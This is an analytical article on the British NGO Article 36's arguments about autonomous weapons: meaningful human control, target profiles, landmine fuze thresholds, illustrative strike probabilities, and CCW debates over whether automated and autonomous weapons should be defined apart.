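# Article 36 on autonomous weapons: sensors, target profiles and human control

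## Background: Article 36 and its call for meaningful human control, 2013 to 2016

An autonomous weapon, in the broad sense, is one that selects and strikes targets without further human action once somebody has switched it on. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) uses the term this way and notes that the user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. Some governments reserve the term for machines that behave less predictably than today's.

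States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and the phrase "meaningful human control" has been part of the talks from the start. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits Article 36, a small British organisation, with coining the phrase.

### The organisation and its forum

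Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash worked together on the campaign to ban cluster bombs before founding Article 36 in 2011, according to openDemocracy's profile *Thomas Nash*. Nash told UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, that they wanted the freedom to work on any weapons issue that needed attention. They took the name from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review whether new weapons are legal.

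Moyes came to weapons policy from mine clearance. According to Article 36's staff page, he set up and managed explosive ordnance disposal projects for the Mines Advisory Group, a UK charity, and later became policy director of Landmine Action and co-chair of the Cluster Munition Coalition. This background shows in his later work. A mine strikes whatever sets it off, without anyone deciding at that moment that it should. In evidence for the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems* (2023), a peer asked him about sentry guns that could fire on people by themselves, and Moyes said the situation was very much that of the antipersonnel landmine.

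In October 2012 Article 36 and six other organisations met in New York and agreed to form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign recounts in *Our first year of campaigning*. The campaign called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any army fielded them. Article 36 hosted the London launch on 23 April 2013 and published a paper on British policy the same day, which it announced in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). Moyes later coordinated the campaign, until 2024.

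The campaign got its diplomatic forum within a year. In November 2013 the 117 states that then belonged to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The CCW is a framework treaty under which states ban or restrict weapons they consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. States had already used it to ban blinding lasers pre-emptively, which was an encouraging precedent for the campaign. But the CCW works by consensus, so one objecting state can block a decision. Nash complained in 2014 that states wanting a "minimalist outcome" too often abused this rule. It still governs the treaty's 2026 Review Conference. Informal meetings of experts followed in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016, and a formal expert group took over in 2017. Article 36 wrote briefing papers for delegates throughout.

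### The law of attacks

Those papers rely on a few rules from the law of armed conflict. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may direct force at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect is excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect. The rule on precautions covers how they conduct the operation. According to *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog, attackers must do everything feasible to ensure that they hit only lawful targets, that their choice of weapon and method minimizes civilian harm, and that they cancel or suspend the attack if circumstances change.

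In law, all of these judgements apply to an individual "attack". A commander does not have to assess every bullet separately, but cannot make a single assessment for a whole war. An attack may include several strikes on several objects. The law does not define precisely where an attack ends, and much of Article 36's argument depends on that imprecision.

### The 2013 paper

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) contrasted two British government positions. In March 2013 Lord Astor, a defence minister, told parliament that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". But two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had issued a doctrine note, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Systems*, describing a scenario in which an unmanned aircraft searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who then authorises an attack. The ministry wrote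 that it would be "only a small technical step" from there to letting the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, without recourse to any human. It said this would be "entirely legal" provided the ministry could show that the controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles and satisfied the rules of engagement.

The ministry conceded that distinction and proportionality were "difficult for a machine to solve" and would probably need artificial intelligence, which it expected in under fifteen years. Article 36 thought the word "solve" was a mistake, because nobody can state the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, and so someone has to make a moral judgement. It also argued that the rules have force because people who are free to break them choose to comply. That argument concerns the nature of law and will not persuade a reader who cares only whether fewer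 civilians die.

Article 36's second criticism has held up better because it concerned weapons already in service. The ministry had suggested that "a degree of autonomous operation" was probably achievable where targets were easy to distinguish and the surroundings uncluttered. Article 36 replied that such weapons existed, citing ship-mounted systems that shoot down incoming missiles and sensor-fuzed munitions, which search a patch of ground for vehicles and fire at what they detect. The usual argument that these weapons were lawful relied on the operator both understanding how the sensors worked and controlling where and for how long they ran. The ministry offered no guidance on how much understanding or control was required.

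By April 2013, Article 36 already held that control depends on the user understanding a weapon's sensors and deciding when and where it operates. These ideas make up most of its later framing, but it had not yet worked out what they implied. It still called these weapons "automated" and warned of a "slippery slope" from them towards greater autonomy, as though the real problem lay with more autonomous weapons.

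The paper's positive demand was for meaningful human control over every individual attack, with three minimum requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners need to know the context of the target area, why the system has suggested a given object as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, immediately and in the longer term.
- **Action.** A person must start the attack by a positive act.
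- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Article 36 added that control would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out several attacks that each needed fresh and timely thought about the target and its surroundings.

The government did not take up the demand, holding that existing law was sufficient and no ban was necessary. In a June 2013 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister said that a person is always involved in setting the parameters of defensive systems with an automatic mode. Article 36 had answered this point two months earlier, arguing that nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters, so every weapon would pass a test that required only that.

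### The 2016 paper and the stretching of "an attack"

Moyes gave the fullest early account of the idea in a background paper for the April 2016 meeting of experts (Article 36, 2016). The paper starts from two premises, which also appear in a companion paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016). The first is that people broadly regard a machine that applies force with no human control as unacceptable. The second is that a person who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising substantive control. These premises rule out the two extremes but give little guidance on the cases in between, which include nearly every real weapon.

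The paper proposes four elements of meaningful human control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent to the people who use it. The user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. A person should exercise timely judgement and action, and be able to intervene while the weapon operates. Accountability should cover both the commander and the wider system that makes and maintains the weapon and supplies the information. The first element is the main addition since 2013. It matters because a commander with excellent information about a village still lacks control over a weapon that behaves erratically there.

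The legal argument is the most original part of the paper. Moyes wrote that machines do not apply law; they run a process that a human commander takes into account when judging whether a planned attack is lawful. Additional Protocol I places its duties on people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. But if a weapon can search a whole district for hours, its user will be tempted to describe everything it does there as a single attack that needs only one judgement at the outset. As weapons become able to do more on their own, what counts as one attack can expand from a local engagement towards a campaign, and someone judging a campaign as a whole can approve, on balance, an operation that contains many individual violations.

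Moyes gives the example of a group of fighting vehicles. If they are in a bounded area that the commander knows, one decision to strike them all may be reasonable. But as the same vehicles are spread over a wider area, and the commander knows less about it, the legal assessment at some point becomes unreasonable. Existing law does not set that point. This also weakens the claim that national weapon reviews are a sufficient safeguard, because reviewers test a weapon against the law of attacks, and that test becomes looser if the meaning of "attack" has loosened.

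This is a forecast about how states will read the law. Article 36 named no government that had argued for the expanded reading, and it conceded that existing law does not straightforwardly impose a very narrow limit on autonomous weapons. The forecast is still plausible, because the law's wording is open to interpretation and armies have a practical reason to read it broadly.

### Why area and duration matter

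The same paper explains why the size of the area and the length of time a weapon operates directly affect control. A commander controls a weapon by predicting what it will do, which depends as much on the surroundings as on the machine. A larger area contains more things the commander does not know about. Over a longer period, people and vehicles come and go, and the commander's own aims may change after launch. As a rough illustration, if objects that could wrongly trigger the weapon appear at a steady rate per square kilometre per hour, the number of unforeseen objects is proportional to area multiplied by time, so doubling both quadruples it.

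Article 36 limited the claim to environments of equal complexity because the rate differs between environments. A commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small piece of land.

Armies already use such limits. Article 36 (2014), a briefing for the first CCW meeting, describes Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that compares radar returns with a stored signature. Users can program it to start searching only at a given point, or to accept targets only inside a designated area. Even these limits were not strict enough for Afghanistan, where the rules of engagement required a person to monitor the missile until impact.

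The United States accepts at least the point about time. The U.S. government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) gives the example of a ceasefire agreed after a strike is authorised but before it is carried out, which can turn an authorised target into an unintended one. Pentagon rules therefore require autonomous weapons to finish an attack within a timeframe that fits the commander's intentions, or to break it off or request further input.

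### Is "meaningful" too vague?

Agreement on the substance did not extend to the phrase "meaningful human control". At the April 2016 meeting, the US delegate, Meier (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, agreed with other delegations that the phrase was subjective and thus difficult to understand. He preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", arguing that the relationship between human and machine extends throughout a weapon's development and use, not just the decision to engage. The legal scholar Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, showed that states could all endorse the phrase while interpreting it differently. One state could take it to require human approval of each action, another could settle for a human who is able to veto, and a third could regard the original programming as enough control.

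Article 36 replied that the critics had focused on the wrong thing. The word "meaningful" marks what is left to negotiate, and if states replaced it with "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary", they would still have to work out which elements of control they require.

This succeeds as an answer to Meier. The US government itself describes "appropriate" as a flexible term that sets no fixed level of judgement, and Reaching Critical Will, a group that reported on the 2016 meeting, could not tell where the US thought the boundaries lay. UNIDIR pointed out that the law of war also relies on terms its treaties don't define, such as "unnecessary suffering".

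However, the reply does not address the other half of the American phrase, human judgement. In 2018 the United States argued that judgement and control are different. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still approve its recommendations by reflex, with hardly any judgement, while automation might free the operator to think. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) had already described control as the means of transmitting human judgement into the working of a machine. The two sides are closer here than they sound, since Article 36's own second premise concerns an operator who presses a button by reflex. They disagree about whether there should be a common minimum. Article 36 wanted a legal requirement for every attack, while the United States said that less human involvement might sometimes be more appropriate and that new international standards would soon be obsolete.

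The space for negotiation was also less neutral than the reply implies. In remarks to the 2015 meeting, Article 36 (2015) said that it would be very difficult to show meaningful human control over fully autonomous systems, and that states should not develop or use weapons for which they could not show it. A government that wanted to keep the option of developing or using such systems therefore had reason to be wary of the phrase, however it was defined.

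Crootof identified the harder problem, which is that a list of elements only moves the argument from "meaningful" to "sufficient information" or "proper training". Article 36 admitted that its four elements did not immediately supply the answers. It later built its proposed rules on one part of the second element, the user's knowledge of what the sensors will register as a target. The vocabulary took some years to settle. The 2014 briefing mostly used the term "proxy indicators", such as heat or shape; the 2016 paper mentioned target "profiles" in passing; and the 2017 paper defined "targeting profiles" as the proxy data taken to indicate a target. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) put the term in its title and used it for the set of conditions under which a weapon applies force.

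## How the framing works: weapons that strike whatever matches a target profile

Until 2019 Article 36 had mostly described what a commander must know, do and answer for. *Target profiles*, which Moyes wrote and Article 36 first published in August 2019, starts with the machine. Delegates to the CCW's expert group could not agree on what they were discussing, because some meant complex future machines and others meant weapons already in service. Moyes looked for what all these weapons have in common and found it in how they get from a sensor reading to a strike.

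### The sensor-analysis-force process

A person lays, launches or switches on the weapon, which sets an "envelope" of time and space in which it operates. Sensors then produce data about the weapon's surroundings, a machine analyses the data, and the weapon applies force if the result meets certain conditions, all without further human intervention. The sensor data determine exactly when and where the weapon strikes within that envelope.

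Article 36 calls this the sensor-analysis-force process. The term covers crude machines as well as sophisticated ones, because the analysis can be a spring giving way under a weight or many layers of computation. The steps can take place in separate objects; for example, a sensor on one aircraft could send data to a missile on another. The envelope covers only the time and area in which the process is running, so a missile that flies fifty kilometres but searches for targets only over the last two has a small envelope.

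### "Where and when" versus "what"

With most guns, artillery shells and aircraft bombs, a person chooses where and when force will land, believing that the target is there. The weapon needs no description of the target and hits whatever is at that location. Moyes calls this applying force to a "where and when". Other weapons apply force to a "what". The user specifies only a kind of target, and the weapon's sensors determine where and when it strikes. Landmines, naval mines, missile-defence systems, certain guided missiles and sensor-fuzed anti-armour munitions work this way.

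Moyes of Article 36 credits the distinction to remarks by Heather Roff, co-author of one of the group's 2016 papers, at that year's CCW meeting of experts. UNODA (2016), the UN's disarmament office, lists Roff on a panel there called "Mapping autonomy". A month earlier, at an ICRC expert meeting where Moyes also spoke, Roff had presented a survey of more than 230 missiles, bombs and similar weapons from the five largest arms exporters. Roff coded almost everything as a one or a zero to avoid the argument over "autonomous" and "automatic". A weapon counted as a one if it could find a target, match it to a stored library and fire. Roff noted that a human has chosen the target when a weapon flies to a set location or follows a laser spot. For the library-matching weapons, Roff thought "detection" was a better word than "selection".

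The two kinds of weapon go wrong in different ways, but the division does not rank them by the harm they do. Faulty intelligence can send a bomb to the wrong house, and Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), in *Target profiles and labels*, an Article 36 podcast, point out that a precision-guided 2,000-pound bomb still destroys a whole building. Someone chose the place where that bomb landed, whereas nobody chose the exact place or moment at which a mine kills someone. If a mine kills the wrong people, one therefore has to ask whether the user could have foreseen what would set it off.

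In his endnotes, Moyes takes up the awkward case of an artillery shell with a contact fuze, which senses the impact and detonates the charge. Strictly speaking, this involves a sensor, an analysis and an application of force. Moyes answers that the shell's ballistic path makes the sensor reading inevitable, so the fuze does not alter the gunner's choice of place and time. This is convincing, and it suggests that a better test than the mere presence of a sensor is whether the reading could fail to occur or could occur somewhere else. A landmine may lie in the ground for years and never go off, so it clearly belongs with the "what" weapons. On this test, so does an anti-aircraft shell with a proximity fuze, which bursts when it passes close to something, though Moyes does not discuss it. That shell can be triggered only during a few seconds of flight along a line the gunner chose, so including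 it would probably restrict armies little.

Missiles that home on a signal an operator has picked out, such as one radar return among several, are harder to classify. The target can move, so nobody sets the exact place and time of the strike, but a person has chosen which object to hit. Moyes puts these missiles in a third category, alongside the other two, because a human has assessed the sensor data. But he allows that the operator may have identified only "a specific sensor-representation" of the object, which could mean a blip on a screen. The operator may have checked the blip against other intelligence, or may just click on whatever the software highlights, the reflexive button-pressing that Article 36 refused in 2016 to count as control. In either case the missile falls outside the category of weapons that strike whatever matches a target profile, so a government could take a weapon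 out of that category by adding a click. Bombs aimed at coordinates that software has proposed raise the same difficulty. The new framing does not cover these cases, so they still have to be addressed through the older demand for meaningful human control.

### What a target profile does

A weapon that strikes a "what" needs an encoded description of what to strike, called a target profile. Moyes (2019), in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, called this a technical necessity. Sensor data must meet at least some of the profile's conditions before the weapon strikes. Many landmines use weight, some anti-armour munitions use a pattern of heat and shape, and certain torpedoes use a ship's acoustic signature. Certain counter-missile systems use a radar signature, which they may combine with speed and heading.

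Armies have good reasons to want such weapons. A profile lets them attack things whose position they do not know or that have not yet arrived. It can also make a weapon faster than a human operator, or precise enough to need less explosive.

The weapon fires when the data match its target profile. The person using the weapon also relies on the profile to predict what it will do in a given place. Article 36 builds on this second role. The prediction is easy to get wrong because a profile only approximates what its designer had in mind, and the machine cannot tell an intended match from an unintended one. In a chapter of FUNAG's *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020), proceedings from a Brazilian foreign ministry foundation, Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 and Moyes call the unintended matches "remainder objects". For a torpedo tuned to the sound of one particular ship, there may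 be hardly any. For a ship's missile-defence system, they include some aircraft, and Minor and colleagues note that such systems have struck civilian planes by mistake.

Moyes expects commanders to know the practical consequences of a target profile, including everything else that would match it, but not the sensor values themselves. For this they depend on the people who test the weapon. If engineers test a heat sensor only on armoured vehicles and then report that it targets armoured vehicles, the commander won't know whether it would also target buses. Machine learning makes testing harder. A system trained on examples to recognise objects can respond to things that look nothing like those objects to a person, and nobody may be able to work out why, so testers cannot easily guess what else to try.

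Designers can narrow a profile to reduce false positives, but this increases false negatives, where the weapon ignores a real target because its sensor data fall slightly outside the profile. A cruder profile misses fewer targets but strikes more things that aren't targets, so the user has to control the surroundings more strictly.

### Two landmines

The simplest target profile in the paper is that of a pressure-activated anti-personnel mine, roughly "weight greater than 10 kg". The mine is meant for enemy soldiers, but a 10 kg threshold does almost nothing to distinguish them from farmers, children, many animals and nearly all vehicles, which also match. An anti-vehicle mine works the same way, with a larger charge and a higher threshold, which Moyes puts at 150 kg. Fewer things match this profile, but tractors and buses still do.

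People on foot can exceed 150 kg, a common threshold for anti-vehicle mines. A person standing still presses on the ground with their own weight, but someone landing from a jump briefly presses much harder. Landmine Action, Moyes's former employer, asked sports biomechanics researchers at Loughborough University to check the threshold. The researchers, whom Article 36 quotes, found that a skipping child can "quite easily" exceed it. For a 30 kg child, that means landing with five times their body weight. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002) reports the same result for people running or getting down from a truck.

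Real thresholds vary widely. In a table of mines that Human Rights Watch compiled, one Brazilian anti-vehicle mine goes off at 60 to 140 kg, the Soviet TM-57 at 120 to 400 kg and some Chinese models at 300 to 800 kg. In the 2021 podcast, Moyes gave a much lower figure, "maybe 30, 50 kilograms or more", but no intact pressure fuze in the table matches it. Users can also change a mine's profile after it leaves the factory. Removing the pressure plate from Pakistan's P2 Mk 2 lowers its threshold from at least 180 kg to 10 kg, which turns it into a very large anti-personnel mine. SIPRI (2014), a Stockholm research institute, found that in some countries anti-vehicle mines had come to threaten civilians more than anti-personnel mines, although that includes people in vehicles as well as people on foot.

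### Mine law as a precedent

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", but has no general ban on anti-vehicle mines. Lawyers therefore have to distinguish the two, and they do so largely by what will set the mine off. Moyes cites this as evidence that governments already accept that the law can regulate target profiles.

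Much of the argument concerned sensitive fuzes such as the tilt rod, a thin mast that detonates the mine when something pushes it over. The American M-15 requires at least 158 kg on its pressure plate but only 1.7 kg against its tilt rod, and a person walking past could easily push that hard. Experts at an ICRC seminar in March 2001 broadly agreed that an anti-vehicle mine with a tripwire as its only trigger should count as an anti-personnel mine. For pressure fuzes, they recommended either a minimum of 150 kg or a design that responds only to pressure over a wide area. Two months later, Landmine Action presented the Loughborough results, which undermined the case for the 150 kg minimum. The wide-area design is easier to defend because a foot presses on only a small area.

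Negotiators had already fought over anti-handling devices, which detonate a mine when someone tries to move it. The treaty's draft text covered attempts to "tamper with" the mine. In Oslo in September 1997, the United Kingdom proposed adding "or otherwise disturb", and Norway then proposed "or otherwise intentionally disturb". Norway's supporters wanted to make clear that an anti-vehicle mine that explodes after an innocent act is an anti-personnel mine, and therefore illegal. The UK accepted the extra word the next day. This account, published by Human Rights Watch, comes from Stephen Goose, who was there for the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and so had a side in the dispute.

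The precedent supports Moyes's basic point, but it is also discouraging. "Intentionally" describes a state of mind, and the 2001 experts had trouble finding a physical difference that a device could measure between deliberate tampering and an accidental knock. Governments also disagreed about the same weapon. Italy decided that a scatterable mine called the MIFF was an anti-personnel mine and scheduled its stock for destruction, while Germany apparently decided that it was not. By early 2002, according to Human Rights Watch, no member state had reported any step to make sure that people could not set off its pressure fuzes. A rule about target profiles is also weak if outsiders cannot find out what the profiles are. In March 2001 a British defence minister assured parliament that no British anti-tank mine broke the treaty, but withheld the fuze types in the same answer (Hansard, 2001).

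### Twenty vehicles

The paper's other main example is a weapon that fires at the heat of vehicle engines. Moyes quotes a 2010 commentary on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, edited by Gro Nystuen and Stuart Casey-Maslen, on real sensor-fuzed munitions. The target profiles of these munitions match the heat and shape of certain military vehicles, but according to the commentary, there was no known analysis of how many civilian objects also match. An attack with these munitions is therefore more likely to be lawful in a desert full of military vehicles than in a town.

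Article 36 says that when such a weapon strikes only once, its chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. Moyes gives no figures, so these are illustrative. Suppose 4 armoured vehicles and 16 civilian ones match the profile, and the weapon is equally likely to strike any of them. The chance that one shot hits an armoured vehicle is 4 / (4 + 16), or 20%. The table changes one factor at a time and assumes that every shot hits a different vehicle.

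| Situation | Armoured vehicles that match | Civilian vehicles that match | Shots | Chance that a given shot hits an armoured vehicle | Civilian vehicles hit, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 16 | 1 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Area doubles and takes in only more civilian traffic | 4 | 32 | 1 | 11% | 0.9 |
| Area shrinks to a quarter, around the armoured vehicles | 4 | 4 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
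| Area shrinks to a quarter, placed at random | 1 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 0.8 |
| All civilian vehicles leave | 4 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Narrower profile | 3 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 0.4 |
| More shots | 4 | 16 | 5 | 20% | 4 |

A smaller area improves the odds only if the commander knows roughly where the targets are. A randomly chosen quarter of the area contains, on average, a quarter of each kind of vehicle, so the odds stay at 20%. Moyes similarly writes that limits on space and time do not by themselves give anyone adequate information. Duration affects the odds because vehicles enter and leave the area. If four more matching civilian vehicles arrive every hour and none leave, the starting case matches the second row after four hours.

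In theory, keeping civilians out works best, and the law already requires it in some cases. A CCW protocol allows certain mines only inside a marked area that is monitored by soldiers and protected by a fence or other barrier. But fences fall down and soldiers flee, and Article 36 adds that such rules tend to shift the burden onto civilians, who have to stay away. The narrower profile in the table triples the odds but misses one armoured vehicle.

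Firing five shots instead of one leaves the odds for each shot unchanged but hits four civilian vehicles on average. It also raises the chance of hitting at least one armoured vehicle from 20% to about 72%, so an army that counted only destroyed armour would think the weapon had improved. The slides in the FUNAG volume compare two real munitions, the BONUS artillery shell, whose 2 submunitions search about 32,000 square metres, and the CBU-97 bomb, whose 40 submunitions cover at least 61,000. If all twenty vehicles were inside both areas, BONUS could hit at most two of them, while the CBU-97 would carry two submunitions for each. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons that aim at individual objects, partly because they contain few submunitions. The size of each explosion also matters, but the table leaves it out by assuming that a strike harms only the vehicle it hits.

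The law sets no minimum percentage, so none of these figures settles whether an attack is lawful. But a commander would need to know figures like these to make that judgement. Moyes thinks it would be wholly unsatisfactory for a commander to explain the destroyed civilian vehicles by saying they did not know such vehicles matched the target profile.

In the FUNAG chapter, Minor and Moyes imagine an anti-personnel weapon with a 10% error rate when it calculates biometric matches, and say it will, with certainty, kill the wrong people 10% of the time. By the same arithmetic, that is true only if 10% of its matches are wrong, and that share depends on who is present. Suppose instead that the weapon recognises every real target and mistakes one in ten other people for a target. Among 10 targets and 90 other people, it would make 10 correct matches and 9 false ones, so nearly half of its strikes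 would hit the wrong person. A commander therefore cannot tell from a test-range error rate how often the weapon will be wrong in a particular street.

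## Whether regulation needs a line between automated and autonomous weapons

A mine that explodes under a weight of 10 kg or more and a munition that searches for hot engines both follow rules that someone fixed in advance. In the early years of the CCW talks, several governments called such weapons automated (or automatic). They wanted the talks to cover only autonomous weapons, by which they meant machines that to some degree determine their own actions.

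### The case for the line

Germany stated the distinction most directly. In April 2018 its delegates told the CCW's expert group that "a proper distinction of automatisation and autonomy is key" to an informed debate. Under the test they supplied in March 2019, which Article 36 quotes, an autonomous system evaluates a changing situation "without reference to a set of pre-defined goals", then reasons about how best to respond. A missile that searches a stretch of sea for a stored radar signature would not count as autonomous, however little its crew does after launch, because people have already given it its goal.

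In April 2018 France and Germany jointly limited the subject to fully autonomous weapons, "which do not exist to date". A French working paper repeated in August that no such weapons existed.

The British defence ministry's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft distinguished automated from autonomous systems by their predictability. It defined an automated system as one that responds to sensor inputs by following predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. It defined an autonomous system as one that understands higher-level intent and chooses its own course of action, and whose individual actions may be unpredictable even if its overall activity is not. China's 2018 position paper gave the strictest definition, listing five traits of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it carries out its whole task without human intervention, nobody can stop it once it has started,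 it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations.

There are good reasons to want such a line. Engineers can test a fixed rule and tell commanders what triggers it, but if a machine forms its own goals, those tests are a poor guide to what it will do. The line also protects weapons that armies depend on and few people object to. A ship's anti-missile gun has seconds to react, so requiring a sailor to approve every shot could sink the ship. A narrow scope might also bring in the military powers, since they would give up only machines that nobody has. Without them, a treaty would mostly bind countries that were never going to build these weapons.

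But that bargain exempts every weapon already in service. China's version would cover almost no future weapons either, because few commanders would want a weapon they cannot stop and the law already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.

### Article 36's argument

In *Target profiles*, Moyes wrote that he would not adopt the terms "automatic" and "autonomous" because his argument did not need them. He did not claim that the distinction is meaningless, and he accepted that some of the arguments about predictability were important. He objected that both labels describe weapons that use the sensor-analysis-force process, and that supporters of the line were dividing a category they had not yet described.

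The states' definitions support him on the common process. The British definition of an *automated* system begins with inputs from sensors. Germany's 2019 list of characteristics is, as Article 36 points out, very close to the sensor-analysis-force process, but adds the condition that the system has no pre-defined goals.

It is less clear that states must define the wider category first, since Germany described its narrower class without naming the wider one. The better reason to start with the wider category is that if diplomats define only the narrow class, the weapons outside it have no name in the talks, and nobody has to explain why the existing rules for them are good enough. Moyes noted the worry that a futuristic focus may "shield from critique" whatever it leaves out. Such a focus also leaves negotiators with little evidence, because armies have no experience with weapons that do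 not exist. Minor (2020), in *'Autonomous' Weapons*, an Article 36 commentary, suggests that principles of control could draw on how armies already manage uncertainty with less advanced sensor-based weapons.

Switzerland had made a different argument against the line in August 2018. Its delegates said that technical sophistication does not define autonomy, because a weapon can be simple and "unintelligent" in design but "highly autonomous in its critical functions", that is, in selecting and attacking targets. Much of the dispute arises because people use "autonomy" for both how elaborate a machine's analysis is and how much the machine does without a person. A pressure mine does only the simplest analysis but operates almost entirely without a person. Germany and Britain based their line on how elaborate the analysis is, while most of the humanitarian worry is about how much the machine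 does without a person.

A fixed rule makes a weapon's response predictable, but the result of using it also depends on what is in the area. In the earlier example of 4 armoured vehicles among 16 civilian ones, a commander could know the target profile perfectly and each shot would still have an 80% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. With some learning systems, the commander is also uncertain about what the machine will treat as a match, and the line between automated and autonomous weapons is meant to identify this additional uncertainty.

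A line meant to separate out unpredictable weapons can still leave some of them on the side it marks as safe. Engineers might train a drone's neural network to recognise tanks and then freeze it before delivery. During its mission, the drone runs a fixed computation towards a goal that people gave it. By Germany's test it is not autonomous, and it arguably also fits the British description of a machine that follows predefined rules. Yet its makers may not know which objects besides tanks will set it off. Moyes avoids this problem by asking governments separately whether they would accept a target profile that changes after activation, and whether they would accept one built by machine learning when the commander does not know which physical characteristics it matches.

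### From the definition to the rules

Article 36's framework can still include Germany's distinction between automated and autonomous weapons. Moyes assumed that a weapon that sets its own goals would also define its own target profiles. Among the rules that states could adopt, he listed a ban on profiles that change, or that the system develops, during use. He wrote that this would prohibit the advanced systems that worried Germany, whose foreign minister had called on states to ban them.

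The reason for the ban is that a commander who judges an attack lawful on the basis of one profile has not judged an attack with a different one. Article 36 also foresaw that a government could avoid further legal review by approving a weapon that can rewrite its profiles, then arguing that later rewriting does not change the weapon. Changing profiles between uses would remain acceptable, provided reviewers had approved the new profile for that weapon and the commander understood it.

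So the line between automated and autonomous weapons has moved, and its new position matters because a mistake in drawing the line does less damage in a prohibition than in the definition. A definition that excludes automated weapons exempts them from every new rule, whereas a weapon that falls outside a prohibition still has to meet the other obligations.

The line has also shifted slightly. A weapon's goal of destroying tanks might stay fixed while the weapon refines its description of a tank from what it senses during the mission. Article 36's rule would ban this weapon, although Germany's definition would not cover it. The new line is also unclear in places. Many radars automatically raise their detection threshold when background clutter increases. Strictly speaking, this changes the conditions for registering a target, but hardly anyone would ban an anti-missile gun for it. Moyes discusses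 a weapon that attacks one kind of object unless it detects certain others nearby, such as an ambulance. He thinks all but the simplest versions soon resemble a profile that changes during use. He is less concerned about a ship's gun that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. Negotiators would therefore argue about how much change to allow, as they once argued about how much independence counts as autonomy.

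China did something similar in a 2022 working paper, which used its five traits to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and allowed for "acceptable" ones that stay under human control. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025, reissued with an executive summary in March 2026) also leaves predictability out of its definition. It proposes a separate ban on weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and singles out machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after an attack has begun.

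### Is the category too broad?

A category that includes both a spring-loaded mine and a drone that learns may seem too broad to be useful. Mines already have their own treaties, and a rule loose enough to cover both weapons might do little to restrict either.

Minor replies that a weapon can be in scope without being banned. States would prohibit some sensor-based weapons and place duties on users of the rest. She adds that every definition in use at the CCW in 2020 fell within the broad category, so a state with a narrower concern would lose nothing by starting with it. This is logically right, just as traffic law covers bicycles and lorries but treats them differently.

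A broad scope still has drawbacks. Moyes concedes that his proposed duties on area and timing are "quite open in their terms". They have to be, because no single number of hours or square kilometres would suit both a naval mine and an anti-missile gun. Governments also have some reason to expect that being in scope would be a burden. One of Moyes's options would prohibit using weapons whose target profiles match both civilian and military objects in places where the two are mixed. He observed that some states may already use weapons that carry this risk. The prohibition would affect an army that owns sensor-fuzed munitions.

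In August 2026, according to the UN transcript, Czechia's delegate was still asking the expert group to avoid wording that could automatically cover accepted defences, such as air and missile defences and the active protection systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at vehicles. But a government can exempt these weapons without drawing a line between automated and autonomous. Under the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, after somebody has activated it, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. An anti-missile gun in automatic mode meets that definition. The directive then exempts certain supervised systems from its special senior-level review if they defend crewed platforms or occupied bases against sudden or mass attacks and fire only at objects. It also excludes mines from its scope by name. These exemptions depend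 on the weapon's type, task, target and supervision, not on how sophisticated its reasoning is. They are also easier to scrutinise than a narrow definition, because anyone can see which weapons the government has left out.

### The definitions now in use

The ICRC has the widest definition of an autonomous weapon. After a person activates the weapon, sensor information triggers the strike based on a "generalized target profile". The technology can be simple or complex and need not include AI, so mines, sensor-fuzed munitions and anti-missile guns all count. The ability to steer itself, or to lock on to a target that people have already defined, does not alone make a weapon autonomous.

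The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft of 18 December 2025, is the most important test of whether governments still need a line between automated and autonomous weapons, because every member state present accepted it. It describes a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target. The chair had just restored the word "identify" and, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, added a subparagraph to address concerns that the word would narrow the scope.

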